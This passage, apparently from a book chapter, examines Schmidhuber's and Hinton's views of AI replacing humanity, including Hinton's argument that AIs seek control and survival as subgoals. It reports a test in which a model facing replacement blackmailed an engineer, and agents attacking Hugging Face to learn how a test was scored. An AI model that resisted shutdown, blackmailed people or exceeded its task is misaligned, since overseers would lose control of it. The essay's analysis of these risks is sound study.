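| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, the structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Still to come when he wrote |

After 2020 the gaps are 10 years, 5 years, 2½ years and so on. They add up to 20 years, so infinitely many turning points would have to occur before 2040. By November 2039 they would come a month apart. The pattern must break down at some point, but there is no way to tell from it when.

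One objection is that he picked the events to fit the pattern. He allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, but archaeologists have found what they take to be stone arrowheads in South Africa that are over 60,000 years old. That would make the bow three times as old as its date in the table, and older than the migration listed above it. Entries as broad as the one for 1400, which runs from the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century to the Scientific Revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth, would also let almost any history fit the pattern.

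The older events also do very little to determine the date. Moving the end point from 2040 to 2006, the year he was writing, changes the distance to each of the first seven by about 5 percent or less, well within his margin. The 2040 date therefore depends on a few recent events, whose importance is the hardest to judge.

Schmidhuber raised much of this criticism himself. He pointed out that he was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, which might tempt him to see patterns that suited his wishes. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted Western printing in about 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years on, and who concluded that history would converge around 1540. He also suggested that people and societies may give equal space in memory to each doubling of the distance into the past. Anyone who remembers that way will always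 see important events speeding up towards their own time. This explains the pattern at least as well as a real convergence does, and it implies nothing about what will happen in 2040.

His shorter list, of breakthroughs in computing, did produce a testable forecast. In *The New AI* (2003), he expected an upheaval by 2015, "if any", and called this a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". The date was good, since neural networks transformed AI in the 2010s. But he had been confident that the upheaval would involve methods like the Gödel machine, and it came from the less rigorous networks he had treated as the practical alternative. For the longer list, *2006* (2007) put the next turning point around 2020. Large language models arrived at about that time, but they are weak confirmation because he had not said what would count as a turning point.

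Schmidhuber's hardware forecast has slipped by decades. In 2006 he expected that single machines would approach the combined computing power of all human brains between 2030 and 2040. In his 2017 essay he expected cheap networks to reach the size of one human cortex after 25 years, in about 2042. Matching ten billion brains would take ten more tenfold increases, which at his rate of one every five years would take until the 2090s. He still used the idea of shrinking intervals in a May 2026 lecture in Rovinj, Croatia, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026).

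### His verdict

Schmidhuber writes in his essay that humans will play no significant part in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." He compares the coming change to the invention of life over 3.5 billion years ago, and thinks it a privilege to witness its beginning and contribute to it. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him. He doubted that the summit of creation was a desirable place anyway, and thought humans should be "delighted" to be part of the process.

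Schmidhuber endorses this future as well as forecasting it. He bases his endorsement on complexity, whereas Minsky based his on the machines being our children. Schmidhuber told the 2017 summit that the universe "wants" to become more complex and more intelligent. If he meant this literally, physics does not support it. If he meant only that complexity has tended to grow, the trend does not make the next step good, any more than the long record of extinctions makes extinction good. People who already value knowledge and discovery for their own sake have a reason to share his delight, but he offers little to anyone who cares mainly about people. He wrote that even those who upload their minds to join the AIs would have to change "beyond recognition" to compete.

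### Left alone like ants

In a 2017 interview, the consultancy BCG asked Schmidhuber whether superintelligence might be dangerous. He replied that most beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, as politicians are in politicians and frogs in frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will be interested in one another. He said that people do not kill ants merely because people are smarter, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

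All the world's ants together weigh much less than all its people. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues combined 489 studies and estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is roughly a fifth of the carbon in all living people. The mistake barely affects the argument, because ants clearly do well in a world full of humans.

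A builder who has nothing against ants may still bulldoze a nest, because he isn't interested enough in them to check the site first. Ants survive as a group because they are tiny, breed fast and can live in places people have no use for. Humans are large, breed slowly and need farmland, fresh water and a mild climate. In those respects we are more like the other large mammals, which have not done well beside a cleverer species. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with 390 million tonnes for people.

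Schmidhuber has a better argument in the resources of space. Earth gets only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so AIs would have little reason to fight us for it. But he also told Tian that the economy of the solar system will become "billions of times larger" than ours, and if it ran on sunlight alone, it would need nearly all of the Sun's output. Collectors closer to the Sun than we are would leave Earth in the dark unless their builders left a gap. The gap would lose them almost no energy, so even slight goodwill would be enough to save us. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay on the same calculation that indifference would not be enough. Hinton's argument that AI will seek control whatever its goals adds to the worry.

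Indifference would be weak protection in the future Schmidhuber himself expects, where trillions of AIs with conflicting goals compete intensely. Earth would be safe only if every AI that could do serious harm ignored it, or if other AIs cared enough to stop those that didn't.

His other reassurance is that AIs will be scientists. He told Fridman that they will at first be fascinated by life and by their origins in our civilisation, then lose interest once they understand life. He called this "protection through lack of interest". The loss of interest follows from his formula, since an agent earns no reward from data it can no longer compress. But people would be at risk in both stages. While AIs were fascinated by us, they could experiment on us as biologists do on mice. Once they lost interest, the curiosity reward would give them no reason to keep us safe.

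In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber predicted that AI's interest in humanity would last longer, because AI historians will want to know in detail how civilisation gave rise to them. That interest wouldn't necessarily lead them to protect us, since historians can work from records. The first principle of his 2008 paper is to store all data and discard none, so a curious AI that followed it would have a strong reason to keep a complete record of humanity but a much weaker reason to protect living people.

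### Risk and slowing down

Schmidhuber has long said that hydrogen bombs on rockets should frighten people more than AI does. He told Tian in 2024 that AI could serve as a weapon but did not "currently" pose new existential threats. He answered the suggestion that AI leaves no room for trial and error by saying that people might as well stop having children, since any baby could grow up to be a serial killer. He argued that educating AIs well would greatly improve the odds, as it does with babies. But unlike AIs, babies inherit human instincts and cannot grow up to make a million copies of themselves.

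Later that year, in his *Masterclass* talk, he said he saw no way to stop an AI arms race, because each great power fears that the others will gain an advantage. He was reassured that, by his estimate, 95 percent of AI research aims to make life easier, and that companies must build things people want to buy. This is a fair point about products, but it does not cover the AIs in his forecast, which no customer would order because they pursue their own goals and leave their makers behind.

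In 2026 Schmidhuber has been helping to build such systems. In a May lecture, according to Media Marketing's summary, he presented AI as not necessarily the end of humanity and perhaps a continuation of the human urge to explore. In a September note, he argues that self-improving software has become practical, but that full self-improvement will also require self-improving hardware. On 24 September Sakana AI announced that he was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor and would help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement. He would probably have declined the post if he wanted self-improving AI to slow down, though accepting it does not show how fast he thinks the field should move.

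## Hinton since 2023: humanity as a passing phase

In May 2023, two days after *The New York Times* reported that he was leaving Google, Hinton said it was "quite conceivable" that humanity would prove to be just a phase in the evolution of intelligence. He was answering Will Douglas Heaven, who interviewed him on stage at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference and asked for the worst outcome he could conceive. Brown keeps this context by putting "At worst" before the remark. Without it, the remark could be read as a neutral forecast, or even as delight like Schmidhuber's, but Hinton told the same audience that he was sounding the alarm.

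### Why biology had to come first

Hinton backed the remark with a short history of intelligence. He uses "digital intelligence" to mean AI that holds its knowledge as numbers, which one machine can copy exactly from another. Evolution could not have produced it directly, he said, because it takes too much energy and too much careful fabrication. Biological intelligence had to evolve first and build the machines, which could then absorb everything people had written and start to learn from the world directly. He said the machines might keep people for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

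The brain does use far less power than the computers used for AI. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), an interview from the same week, Hinton says the brain runs on about 30 watts. A single chip of the kind companies then used to train large models draws 400 watts or more, and they ran thousands at once. Digital chips need the extra power because each component has to settle on a clean 0 or 1, so that a program gives the same result on every machine. Brain cells use less energy and are less exact, and no two brains have the same wiring. In his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a way of training networks without back-propagation, Hinton had considered giving up this exactness. He suggested that hardware that worked more like a brain could save a great deal of energy, but that whatever it learned would be lost when the hardware failed.

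This history explains why biological intelligence came first, but it doesn't show that machines will replace it. Bacteria, for example, came long before animals and still outnumber them. For humanity to be only a phase, digital intelligence would also have to be better than ours and take control, and Hinton argues for both claims. Machines need people to run the power stations, but that protects us only until machines can run them. Butler made much the same point in 1863.

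### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton told The Spectator that for 49 of the 50 years he worked on neural networks, he believed brains were better. Then he was shocked to find that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the large language models of 2023 had about a trillion, yet he reckoned that the models knew a thousand times as much as any one person. By those figures, a model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain. Hinton suspected that back-propagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

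The comparison leaves out how much text each has read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years, and developers trained that year's large models on hundreds of times as many. So the person learns more per word, although the model stores more per connection. That would seriously handicap a model that ran short of text, but Hinton doubts that it will matter for long. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his argument that a model can reason from one of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and then learn from the contradiction without new data. On those grounds he predicted in May 2026 that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. On the morning of his talk, an AI had proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch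 of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. A decade already looks too cautious, since a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude, followed in November.

His second argument for digital intelligence concerns sharing. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio interview from late 2023, he imagines 10,000 copies of one network, each looking at different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and all of them apply the average:

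new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀₀) ÷ 10,000

Here Δ₁ is the list of changes that the first copy computes, Δ₂ the second copy's list, and so on. Because every copy makes the same change, they stay identical, and each has in effect learned from all 10,000 sets of data. People can't do this because one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another's brain, so we have to put what we know into words.

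People take in knowledge slowly through words. A person would need about 250,000 years to take in a trillion 16-bit weights at the two bits a second that Landauer measured for human memory. Most of those bits carry little knowledge, but even if only one in ten thousand mattered, it would take 25 years. Hinton overstated one point when he said that whatever one copy learns, all the others know instantly. The chatbots of 2023 pooled their learning during training, but the copies that talked to customers ran on fixed weights.

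Exact copying also makes digital minds immortal. If the hardware fails, anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on another machine. Minsky had hoped that engineers would give living people this kind of survival, but Hinton said at EmTech, "we've got immortality, but it's not for us."

### How a subgoal becomes a takeover

Hinton doubts that a better form of intelligence would do as we tell it. A system gets more done if it can set its own subgoals, as a traveller to America does by first working out how to reach an airport. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost every aim. Hinton told The Spectator that a baby in a highchair has already found this out when it drops its spoon again to make its mother pick it up. A clever enough AI would find it out too, without anyone giving it a wish for power, and might conclude that the best way to finish its work is to stop people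 interfering. Schmidhuber's reassurance that AIs will take no more interest in us than we do in ants would therefore not satisfy Hinton.

Survival is a subgoal of the same kind, since an AI that no longer exists can't finish anything. Hinton doubts that an off switch would help, because even a machine that could only talk would persuade the person in charge of the switch to leave it alone, for example by warning that the electricity would fail and people would starve.

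The argument shows that control is useful, but not that every AI will seize as much as it can. A traveller who needs a taxi to the airport has no reason to take over the taxi company. The danger grows when a task has no natural end, as with Minsky's chess machine, or when people are the obstacle. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would understand that people wanted the reduction for their own sake. Hinton added that this understanding is not enough if the AI cares mainly about the goal and not our well-being.

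Hinton often cites a 2025 test in which an AI model, facing replacement, threatened to expose an engineer's affair. He told an interviewer that it did so spontaneously, but this is too strong, because Anthropic's testers had written the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is better evidence of AI acting spontaneously. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the platform during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

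Hinton also argues from natural selection. If several AIs compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and he sees no reason why being nice to humans would help it do so. But people currently decide which models to copy, and they mostly copy the ones they find useful, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. The argument becomes much stronger once AIs control their own copying.

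### Best guess and greatest fear

In May 2023 Hinton would not say how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. When The Spectator pressed him, he cited a rule that he loosely credited to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, which is to say 50 percent when there are two alternatives and you understand very little about them. But the answer depends on how you list the alternatives. If they are extinction, survival under machines and survival in charge of them, the same reasoning makes the chance of extinction one in three.

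Hinton had earlier considered an AI takeover conceivable. By October it was his best guess, though he hoped he was wrong. The University of Toronto reports that at the event where he said this, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel wondered whether AIs might take our side because they find us interesting. She pointed out that she could interest Hinton without being smarter than him, as long as she knew something he didn't. This hope is reasonable for the early years, but it gets weaker as machines absorb what people know and gather experience of their own.

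RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025) quotes Hinton as saying his greatest fear is that digital beings "turn out to be a better form of intelligence than people". He said anyone who wants to know what life is like below the top intelligence should "ask a chicken". Chickens outnumber people by more than three to one and are in no danger of extinction, but people kill most of them young. A species can therefore be numerous under a more intelligent one while its members fare badly.

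### The mother and the baby

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that companies build "maternal instincts" into AI. Shein (2025), in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

Hinton had touched on this idea earlier. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he hopes that we might keep AIs caring more about people than about themselves, then adds, "But maybe not." He also told *The Spectator* in 2023 that a mother and baby were the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He took little comfort from it at the time, because he expects the gap in intelligence between AI and us to be much larger than the gap between a mother and her baby.

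Hinton had become more hopeful by December 2025. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) contains his fullest account. He said technology bosses picture AI as a brilliant executive assistant that does the work while they take the credit, an arrangement he considered hopeless once the assistant is much smarter than they are. Evolution, he said, solved a similar problem for babies by making their crying unbearable to mothers, rewarding care with hormones and making mothers truly love their children. An AI with similar instincts could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off. If one AI mother went rogue, others would have to restrain it.

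The point about rewriting is sound, since an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. But an AI with slightly wrong goals would protect those just as firmly, so engineers would have to get the instincts right before the machine was strong enough to resist correction. Nobody knows how to do that. Hinton says that evolution put a huge amount of work into mothers, but he has no design for producing such instincts in a machine.

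He also gave Zhao an objection that he did not apply to his own plan. He said he finds talk of aligning AI with human values confusing because people disagree, and a line cannot be parallel to two lines that are at right angles to each other. A motherly AI would face the same problem, since loving everyone would not tell it whose wishes to follow when they conflict.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN in the week of the Las Vegas speech that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton accepts that people would not be in charge under his proposal. A baby can summon its mother, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and what it may touch. People would also remain dependent on the machines, whereas a baby grows up. If Hinton's plan worked perfectly, it would prevent human extinction, but machines would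 still succeed people as the leading intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise that AI companies are making beings. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying they make "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. If he is right, it makes little sense to hope for a mother's love from such a system. The danger of a takeover would remain, because a takeover requires only that a system plan and act. Hinton told WNYC Studios that a chess computer is built to try to win even though it has no ego that thinks about winning.

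Hinton sees little effort to create such care, whether or not it is possible. He told the Sana AI Summit in May 2026 that competition between bands of chimps had made our ancestors loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would likewise produce beings that aren't nice to us. He told Zhao that countries could still share methods for making an AI not want control, because these are more or less separate from the methods for making it smarter, which countries could keep secret.

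### Ten percent or zero

Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, according to Lichtenberg. This is consistent with his best guess that machines will take over, because people could survive a takeover. When Zhao asked him for the worst case, he said that humans would become "either extinct or irrelevant".

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate in September 2026. In an interview reported in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Ezra Klein described the 10 to 20 percent to him as the chance of societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He also said such predictions could scare young people away from college. According to the Chinese technology report *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (快科技, 2026), he brought up Hinton's old forecast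 that AI would replace radiologists within five years.

That 2016 forecast was wrong. Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but a decade later hospitals still need them. Huang's explanation is that reading scans is one task within a job whose purpose is to diagnose and care for patients. Hinton has also underestimated the speed of AI progress. He told Zhao that in about 2015 he would have said AI that could answer any question like a mediocre expert was 30 years away, and it took less than ten. His record is a reason to distrust his dates, but it gives no particular reason to think he overstates the risk.

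Huang is right that the number isn't based on a calculation. Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN in August. He also argues against long-range forecasts by comparing them to driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog blocks 99 percent of the light from a car's tail lights, 200 yards blocks 99.99 percent, so a driver who sees well at 100 yards sees nothing at 200. He told Zhao that five years is likewise too far ahead to predict AI. The same objection would apply to an estimate for the next 30 years.

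But the fog hides good outcomes as well as bad ones, and Huang's figure is more precise than Hinton's. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him as giving AI doomsday "a 0% chance". Ruling something out completely takes much better evidence than calling it fairly unlikely, and Huang, whose company sells AI chips, offered none. The two men are closer on what to do. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang wants laboratories that can't control their models to withhold them, and supports auditors. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel.

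Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that Hinton answered Huang in October by saying "We're creating alien beings", and that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In late November, *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, carried his reply to the charge of irresponsibility, which was that researchers who believe AI threatens human survival would be irresponsible to keep quiet. That is a good defence of speaking out, and it would be equally good if the figure were 1 percent. He also said that if he could give a self-improving superintelligence only one overriding instruction, it would be "Be nice to people". Minsky's 1984 warning about benevolent machines applies to this kind of instruction.

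Earlier that month Hinton told *The Guardian* that we might have been better off if nobody had developed AI. *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, adds that he feared a "Chernobyl" of AI by the end of 2027, with widespread power cuts or serious disruption to finance. He had already told WNYC Studios in 2023 that it was "not unreasonable" to say we might have been better off without AI, and had compared AI to fossil fuels.

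Hinton's view of what people can do has changed more than his forecast has. In 2023 he saw no chance of a pause and said he had no advice to give. In September 2026 he briefed US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act, and by November he wanted to slow AI down. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes him as seeing a "significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity, but also many things people could still do to prevent it.

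### Why he sides with people

Hinton told Zhao that he believes AI is already conscious, so he does not object to succession on the ground that machines lack experience. He gave the example of a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points to the wrong place. When it learns of the prism, it says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton argues that the chatbot would be using "subjective experience" exactly as we do, to describe what the world would have to be like for its perception to be accurate. The example shows that a machine could use the words correctly, but philosophers who think that experience involves something more will not accept that the chatbot has any.

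If Hinton is right, the machines that replaced us could go on thinking, discovering and feeling, and do at least the first two better than we can. Hinton told RNZ that this would be "a bad thing for people", because nobody would need us any more. Someone who valued intelligence wherever it occurred would still look forward to it. At the Sana summit, Hinton said that people are special to other people, but that he doesn't think "there's anything about us that the AIs won't get in the end."

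These remarks suggest that he sides with humans because he is one. In his interviews of 2025 and 2026, he appeals to no principle that ranks our interests above those of a cleverer conscious being. He may not need one, since parents can put their own children first without claiming that they are the best in the world. But this loyalty is hard to reconcile with his plan for AI mothers. If machines are conscious, he is asking engineers to create minds that care more about us than about themselves, much as Moravec proposed robots that would enjoy their bondage. Hinton was more even-handed when he told Kennedy that we are putting far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.
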